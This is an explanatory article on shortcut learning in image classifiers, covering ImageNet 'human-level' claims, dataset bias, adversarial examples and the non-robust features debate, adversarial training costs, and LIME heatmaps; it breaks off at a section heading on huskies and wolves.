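# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and what benchmark accuracy shows about understanding

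## What a high benchmark score was taken to show, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to learn unintended rules that work on the usual tests but fail when conditions change. The best-studied cases are in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. From about 2013, researchers found that invisible changes to an image could make classifiers with excellent test scores give wrong answers, and that other classifiers depended on backgrounds, surface textures or the marks that hospitals leave on X-rays. These results surprised people who had taken a good test score as evidence that a classifier understood images.

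### How a classifier is trained and scored

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic and produces one score per category. Its parameters, often many millions of adjustable numbers, determine what the arithmetic does.

Training starts with random parameters and a collection of images that people have labelled. The network processes a small batch of images, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. A standard formula turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss for an image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. In gradient descent, the training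 program uses calculus to find the direction of change in each parameter that would reduce the loss, moves each parameter slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. The procedure takes no account of why a label is correct, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

A large network can memorise its training images, so developers score it on others. They usually split the collected data at random into a training set and a test set. This makes the test set i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that its images come at random from the same source as the training images. For a classifier *f* and *n* test images *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the test error is the share of images for which *f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ. It estimates the probability that *f* will be wrong on a new image from the same source. This estimate can be very precise, with a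 standard error of about 0.07 percentage points for 100,000 test images and an error near 5%.

The estimate applies only to images from that source, and it measures the classifier's answers, not how it reaches them. Two classifiers that give the same answers on those images get the same score, even if one responds to the object and the other to the lawn behind it.

### ImageNet and the comparison with people

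A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled data on which researchers score and compare models. The most important one for this topic is the yearly competition that began in 2010 and used part of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers took photographs from Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to check their contents, and gave each one a single label out of 1,000. Competitors trained on about 1.2 million images and submitted answers for 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers collected new photographs for the test, using some of the same methods as for the rest. The test was therefore approximately i.i.d., although it was not made by a random split.

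Many photographs contain several objects, but only one of them is labeled. The official measure was therefore the top-5 error, which is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the five categories a program outputs.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
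| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points, and a year later nearly every team used networks of that type. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which reports results from combining several networks of up to 152 layers.

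Russakovsky and colleagues also tested people, using a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 category names, each with 13 example photographs, and asked the person to pick five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two trained annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. The "human-level" figure that later researchers tried to beat is the first annotator's 5.1%.

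In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that six networks combined had an error of 4.94%, to their knowledge the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% the same month. Both results were close to a tie with the human figure, which was measured on only 1,500 images and so has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

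GoogLeNet and the first annotator also made different kinds of mistakes, which the totals don't show. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the annotator's errors, but only 7% of GoogLeNet's, to fine distinctions, such as those among the benchmark's 120 or so kinds of dog. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects (21% of its errors), colour-filtered photographs (13%), and sketches, statues and plush toys (6%). None of the annotator's errors came from an object being small, a drawing or a toy.

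### The inference from the score

He et al. wrote that their result on one dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Microsoft, their employer, repeated this caution in its publicity but also made stronger claims. Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, wrote of the algorithm "eclipsing human understanding". In December 2015 Microsoft announced accuracy that "meets and sometimes exceeds human-level performance", though it added that the tasks were very narrow. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still mentions "super-human" performance, and treats the benchmark as having essentially served its purpose once the winning error reached 2.25% in 2017.

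Such language rested on an inference that few people spelled out: the model scores well at naming objects, so it recognises objects. An i.i.d. test supports the claim that the model will do well on more pictures from the same source. To conclude that it recognises objects, one must also assume that it would do well on pictures from other sources, and that it gets its answers from the object and not from something that happens to accompany it. Both assumptions are easy to make because they would be true of a person who named 95% of the pictures correctly.

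In 2011 the competition's organisers added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, to check whether algorithms had learned the object's appearance rather than its surroundings. Russakovsky and colleagues later took the best result for each category from the 2012 to 2014 entries. They found that programs correctly named very large things, such as mosques, boathouses and steel arch bridges, 96.4% of the time but located them only 73.4% of the time. For large things, such as killer whales and schooners, the figures were 97.0% and 82.4%. They concluded that distinctive backgrounds made the very large things easier to name. This evidence is indirect, since a bridge may be hard to box for other reasons, but the benchmark's own results contained it some months before the first "human-level" announcement.

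### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

A toy experiment shows more clearly than photographs can that a network can score well without learning what it was meant to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) drew 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers learned to classify the training images without error. On 2,000 test images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned to use the position of the objects rather than their shape.

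At least three rules fit the training images perfectly: judge by shape, judge by location, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). New test images made the same way would have the same regularities, so all three rules would score 100% on them. Adding more such images would not help distinguish between the rules. The training data also gave no indication of which rule the researchers wanted the network to learn.

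Telling these rules apart requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses images that differ systematically from the training images. A classifier that relies on location fails when the shapes are placed at random, and one that counts white pixels would fail if their sizes were random. Each test rules out only the cues it varies. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and, in this case, averages the results over the whole image, so it can make little use of location. It scored 100% on the randomly placed shapes, which shows that it did not rely on location. But the moons in the test were still smaller than the stars, so the network could equally have reached that score by counting white pixels.

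Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets, from broadest to narrowest: all possible rules, rules that solve the training data, rules that also solve an i.i.d. test, and the intended solution. The rules excluded at each step represent a different kind of failure.

| Kind of rule | Training images | I.i.d. test | O.o.d. test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever a white pixel is present |
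| Overfitting rule | works | fails | fails | Store the label of each training image |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Go by location |
| Intended rule | works | works | works | Go by shape |

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on i.i.d. tests but fails where the intended rule, the one the builders had in mind, would succeed. Unlike overfitting, which random test sets were designed to catch, a shortcut passes those tests.

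A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the collected data but not in general, like the one between the top right corner and stars. A shortcut is a trained model's use of such a link, so data can contain a spurious correlation without the model learning a shortcut. Both networks trained on images in which location predicted the label, but only one of them used location. Even careful data collection can produce spurious correlations. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a representative sample of cow photographs will contain a lot of grass, and a classifier that detects grass will do well on those photographs but fail on one of a cow on a beach.

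These definitions depend on which rule counts as intended, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is "in the eye of the beholder". For a task like recognising a cow, nobody can write the intended rule down in full. Whether a model has taken a shortcut therefore depends on what its builders wanted and on which o.o.d. tests people have run. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should have a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty to defeat most current models. The last condition makes sense for driving research forward, but because it selects hard tests, failures on them do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

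### A horse and twelve datasets

Psychologists had met the same problem in animals long before. Around 1900 Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, most of which, according to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. He also used blinders to control whether Hans could see the questioner. In *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, Pfungst reported that the horse needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans was right in 50 of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 2 of 35 when he could not. People tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse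 reached it, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed. Von Osten did not know he was giving a signal. More of the usual exhibitions would only have produced more correct answers, because a questioner who knew the answer was nearly always in view.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) gave the early warning in computer vision, a year before neural networks began to dominate the ImageNet competition. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. Guessing would be right 8% of the time. The best version of the classifier reached 39%, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data. Differences in subject matter explain some of this, since one collection may contain more city streets and another more countryside. So they repeated the test with only cropped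 pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still reached 61%, against 20% for guessing. One collection had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

Torralba and Efros then trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars in each of six collections and tested each one on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures with cars above those without. It averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. The classifier trained on Caltech-101, a set of tidy pictures with the object in the middle, fell from 96.9% to 26.7%. But the one trained on ImageNet did as well on the PASCAL collection (36.0%) as the one trained on PASCAL itself (35.2%). For pictures of people, the ImageNet and PASCAL classifiers even averaged higher on the other collections than on their own, because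 some of the other test sets were so easy. A drop between collections therefore depends on both how narrow the training data is and how difficult the new test is. It may also reflect disagreement over labels. If a collection defines a car as the rear of a racing car, they remark, no reasonable algorithm will apply the word to a family saloon seen from the side.

Torralba and Efros used hand-designed image features and older learning methods, so the problem did not begin with deep networks. They also described what would later count as a shortcut. They noted that boats nearly always appear on water, so nothing forces a "lazy classifier" to attend to the boat unless the training data include plenty of rivers and lakes without boats.

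The following year, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) called the presence of such bias "well-known in the computer vision community". Researchers could know about the general problem without knowing which cues a given network was using. Over the next eight years, groups with different purposes gathered evidence about those cues piecemeal, under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues brought this evidence together under the name "shortcut learning" and argued that many of the failures had a common pattern. They were more cautious about adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to make a model misclassify them, and attributed these to shortcuts "at least partly".

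## Adversarial examples and images that fool classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for these slightly altered images and made them for every network they studied, including AlexNet. Invisible changes to a photograph could change how a network classified it, although it had seemed safe to assume they would not.

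### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues turned that assumption into an optimisation problem. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let *f* be the classifier, and let *l* be any wrong label. The task is to find the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier output *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

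Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so the researchers minimised *c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) instead. The loss is the ordinary training loss, computed as if the wrong label *l* were correct, so lowering it pushes the classifier's answer towards *l*. The constant *c* sets the penalty on large changes, and the researchers adjusted it to find a small change that still made the classifier answer *l*. The procedure resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the pixels change.

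"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows randomly selected photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, next to altered versions that a person can't tell from the originals. AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

In their experiments on MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes chosen by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left the digits easy for people to read, but the classifier got none of them right. The score of zero is guaranteed, because the search continues until the label changes. The surprising result was that it needed changes only about a sixteenth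 as large as the noise.

The same kind of network had an error of about 1.5% on ordinary test digits. Szegedy and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for how a network could have such a low error and still be fooled by adversarial images. These images might be so improbable that a random test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to almost every ordinary image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any point on a line.

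The changes could also have exploited quirks of one particular network. To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Changes that always fooled one network gave the other an error of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. But when the researchers scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the other network got 43% of the digits wrong, against 2.7% for random noise. So the smallest changes are mostly specific to one network, but enlarging them in the same direction often fools a network trained on entirely different images. This transfer between networks became the main fact that later explanations had to account for.

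### Why many tiny changes add up

Researchers at first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were vulnerable because they were too close to linear.

A linear classifier multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, *w*·*x*. If an attacker adds a change *η* to the image, the score becomes *w*·*x* + *w*·*η*. If each input can change by at most *ε*, the score increases most when the attacker adds *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtracts *ε* wherever it is negative, so *η* = *ε* sign(*w*). Each change then adds *ε*|*w*ᵢ| to the score. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the score rises by *εmn*. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even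 though the limit on each input stays the same.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by 1/255, a single brightness step. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.01 × 1/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. In a two-category classifier that uses the standard logistic formula to convert its score to a probability, a shift of 5.9 would turn 95% confidence in the right answer into 5%. A shift of 0.015 would change the confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

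This explains why noise and chosen changes affect the digits differently. The explanation assumes that the weights stay about the same size as the number of inputs grows, which does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Close to a given image, the loss *J* then behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels, with its gradient ∇ₓ*J* in the role of the weights. The same reasoning gives the most damaging change:

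*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)),

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters and *y* for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, where the earlier search needed a whole optimisation.

| Classifier | Images | *ε* | Error under attack | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
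| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Goodfellow and colleagues altered the pixels of images of digits by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. These changes were visible, but the researchers argued that they were acceptable because each pixel of a digit records little more than ink or no ink, and people could still read the digits easily. A much smaller change, of 0.007, made GoogLeNet label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. That is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

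The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation. So is the failure of the linear classifier, since it has no deep layers that could cause the failure. Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded, more broadly, that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade, because they work well on natural images but fail on improbable ones.

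Their experiments support the narrower claim that, whatever the classifiers had learned, their answers could still change when an image was altered in ways people cannot see. The linear argument shows how a classifier can be this sensitive, but not why training produces those particular weights, or whether the patterns the classifier responds to have anything to do with pandas.

### Confident answers to unrecognisable images

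In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from scratch that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with high confidence. Their program kept the highest-scoring image for each category. At each step it picked one of these images, mutated it at random, and replaced the best image in any category where the mutated version scored higher.

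"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (Nguyen et al., 2015) describes evolving images to fool classifiers, using two ways of representing the images. In one, each pixel could mutate separately, which produced images resembling television static. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. A classifier trained on MNIST labelled images of both kinds as digits with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits.

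A copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of breeding, the network's median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, although it exceeded 99% in 45 of them. Patterned images fooled the network more easily, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, close to its confidence on real photographs.

The patterned images suggest what the network responded to. An image that scored highly as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and one that scored highly as a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Many images repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this to suggest that the network had learned small and medium-sized parts of objects rather than how the parts fit together. A network that had learned the overall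 structure of a remote control should be less confident when an image has far more buttons than a real one.

The high confidence is less informative, because a standard classifier's probabilities have to sum to one and none of its categories is "none of these". Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that training teaches such a classifier to tell categories of objects apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from non-objects. Red stitching on white may well be better evidence for a baseball than for any of the other 999 categories.

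Nguyen and colleagues collected images that had fooled an MNIST network, then trained a new network with an extra class for them. The new network learned to reject these images, but the evolutionary algorithm then produced others that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. The lack of a "none of these" answer therefore cannot fully explain why the networks are fooled.

### Patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label

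Most of these explanations treat adversarial examples as a defect in the classifier that better training might remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many adversarial examples come from the data. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label. Classifiers learn these patterns because they are useful, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

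They define a feature as any function *h* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two categories with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *h*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* greater than 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change *δ* to each image:

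E[min over *δ* of *y* · *h*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* greater than 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse its association with the label by making small, allowed changes to the image. Suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the allowed changes can shift it by only 0.1. An attacker cannot reverse its sign. But if another feature averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and the same changes can also shift it by 0.1, an attacker can reverse the sign of those averages. This second feature is weak evidence by itself, but a classifier can combine thousands like it. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

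To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a new target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent every category to another one.
3. They altered the image slightly so that the classifier output the target label.
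4. They stored the altered image with the target label as its official label. A picture that plainly showed a bird might now carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have classified ordinary photographs no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten categories.

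| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower scores but stronger evidence. Suppose it relabels birds as "cat". Every training image labelled "cat" then looks like a bird, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real birds cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network could recognise real cats only by learning the faint pattern that the alteration had added, and it classified a large share of the test images correctly.

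This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on different photographs of cats will tend to find the same faint patterns, so reversing a pattern to fool one network will tend to fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one original network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

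Non-robust features only partly fit the term "shortcut". As with shortcuts, classifiers that rely on them do well on an i.i.d. test and fail under attack. But grass behind a cow predicts the label only because of where people photograph cows, whereas a non-robust feature may predict it in every natural photograph of a cow, on grass or on a beach. Calling such a feature a shortcut assumes that the intended rule depends partly on human perception.

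### Replies to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might have carried faint traces of visible features into the relabelled images. He trained a linear model on these images using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random target labels, the model scored 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test, so visible features explain part of that result. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly accounted for most of the accuracy in the fixed-rule experiment.

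Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its answers, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this was close to their own view. The new network does pick up features from the old one, but it could do well on ordinary photographs only if those features were useful there.

In the most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained the same way from different random starting points. The usual attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time and pushed a newly trained network to the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. His version fooled its target 98.6% of the time and the new network 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the resulting network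 scored 2.5% on normal test images, which showed that these adversarial examples contained nothing that helped with real photographs.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust, so the vulnerability in this task came from overfitting.

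Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, enough that removing defects from classifiers will not solve the problem. They added that Nakkiran's images supported their account of transfer, since the images from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that did not fool it.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether changes made to fool the original also altered the copies' outputs. If they did not, the researchers counted the image as a bug. When only very small changes were allowed, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs, but beyond a certain size, most attacks used non-robust features. The two kinds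 also behave differently when the image is flipped, cropped or slightly rotated. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of images designed not to transfer went back to the right one.

One of the original experiments has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with larger allowed changes to the images, the classifier was only 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained specifically to resist attacks. So removing non-robust features from the data, at least by this method, does not remove the vulnerability.

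Researchers also disagree about how real the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a truly useful feature should also help in other kinds of learning, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They made training sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and measured how much of the normal accuracy each preserved. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features preserved 64.5% in ordinary training with labels but 7.4% in contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels to match different views of the same image. Robust features preserved 88.0% and 77.5%, respectively. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

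All these features, including the robust ones, came from networks trained with labels. This could have favoured training with labels, but the robust features still carried over well to other kinds of training. Ilyas and colleagues' result holds for classification, since the patterns predict labels in unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues show that predicting labels does not make the patterns informative about images in general.

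### Training against attacks, and what it costs

An obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed ordinary digits with digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, generating new altered digits as the network changed. The error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, because random noise seldom changes an image in a direction that causes misclassification. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

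Modern adversarial training is built on the same idea with stronger attacks. It chooses the parameters *θ* to solve

minimise over *θ* the average of [maximum over *δ* of loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)],

where no pixel may change by more than *ε*. The inner maximum is the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. A program approximates the worst change by projected gradient descent, which means taking several small fast-gradient-sign steps and, after each one, trimming any pixel change that exceeds *ε*. With ten steps, a common choice for CIFAR-10, each round of training costs about nine times as much as usual.

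Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack has altered them. It can only overstate the classifier's resistance, because a better attack might find changes that the first one missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with the best ordinary ones. The figures below are for the most robust model on RobustBench for each benchmark.

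| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed change per pixel | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Best ordinary model, unaltered images | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Most robust model, unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Most robust model, under attack | 75.28% | 62.12% |

More than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack. That is a large improvement over an ordinary classifier, which gets almost nothing right under the same attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better ones elsewhere.

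The robust models also do worse on unaltered images. Part of the gap in the table exists because the best ordinary models have different designs and sometimes more training data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A drop is expected under Ilyas and colleagues' account, because adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that help on normal images. But it is not inevitable in every task. They also described an artificial task on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find that classifier.

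More computing power would improve robustness only slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and fitted curves to the results. Their best model reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. From the curves, they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

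Some of the remaining errors may be due to the altered images rather than the classifier. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, along with the AI model GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 altered images that their best model had misclassified. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unclear or had made it look like another category to people too. Leaving out the invalid images raised the model's score to 79.49%. The raters were few and not independent, so the exact number is uncertain, but a limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these tiny pictures show.

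### From worst cases to ordinary decisions

An error rate under attack is the share of images with at least one misclassified neighbour within the allowed distance. It does not estimate how often a classifier will fail when nobody is searching for one. In the experiment with two halves of MNIST, the networks got about 2% of the unaltered test digits wrong, and random noise as large as the adversarial changes raised this to no more than 2.6%. A classifier that fails on every image under attack can still be as reliable on photographs from its usual source as its i.i.d. test score indicates.

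One clear example of a successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a classifier responds only to what people can see in an image. It reveals much less about why the classifier gave the right answer to the original photograph. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish between sensitivity to a pattern and reliance on it. In the worked example with 150,528 inputs, the attack made a great many small effects act in the same direction, whereas in an ordinary image they would largely have cancelled out. The effects that changed the classifier's answer therefore need not be the ones that produced the original answer.

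The relabelling experiment is better evidence of reliance, because it shows that networks can learn non-robust features and use them to classify normal photographs. But those features were the only things in the training data that led to the right answers. A network trained on correctly labelled images can also use visible shapes, and the 43.7% does not measure how much it relies on shapes and how much on non-robust features.

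Resistance to attack also does not show that a classifier follows the intended rule. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time, but this average was inevitable because exactly one of each pair had to match the person's choice. Another 17 robust models are more informative because they had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These images were chosen to be divisive, so the gap may be smaller on everyday photographs.

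Adversarial training protects only against the changes it includes, which are small. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them could score well under attack, because altering each pixel by 4/255 does not replace the grass with a different background.

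## Explanations of single decisions, and which famous examples hold up

To find out whether a classifier recognises cows by the animal or by the grass, researchers can try to work out which parts of a single photograph its answer depended on. The result is usually a heatmap, a picture marking the parts that an explanation method has identified as driving the decision. Two of the best-known examples of shortcuts came from heatmaps. One was a husky classifier that researchers had made bad on purpose, and the other was a horse classifier that had gone wrong by accident. A third, much older example, about a network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, probably never happened.

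### Hiding parts of an image

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain one decision, LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the label being explained. Then it fits a simple formula that predicts these probabilities from which patches were visible.

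The formula, *g*, is a weighted sum with one weight per patch. The program chooses the weights to

minimise Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²,

where *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for it, and *z*′ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. The factor *π*(*z*) gives more influence to copies that are close to the original image. The program also limits how many patches can have a weight, so that a person can take in the result. The heatmap shows the patches with positive weights.

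Suppose an image has only two patches, a dog and the snow behind it, and a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.85 with the dog greyed out, 0.15 with the snow greyed out, and 0.10 with both greyed out. The formula 0.10 + 0.05 × dog + 0.75 × snow, where each variable is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out, fits all four results, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the snow. A real photograph has many more patches, and the formula fits only approximately. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image to explain the decisions of Google's Inception network with LIME. When the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME marked the fretboard, a reasonable source of confusion because both instruments have one.

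LIME's weights describe how the classifier behaves near one image and may be quite different for the next. LIME also misses any cue spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

### Huskies, wolves and 27 students

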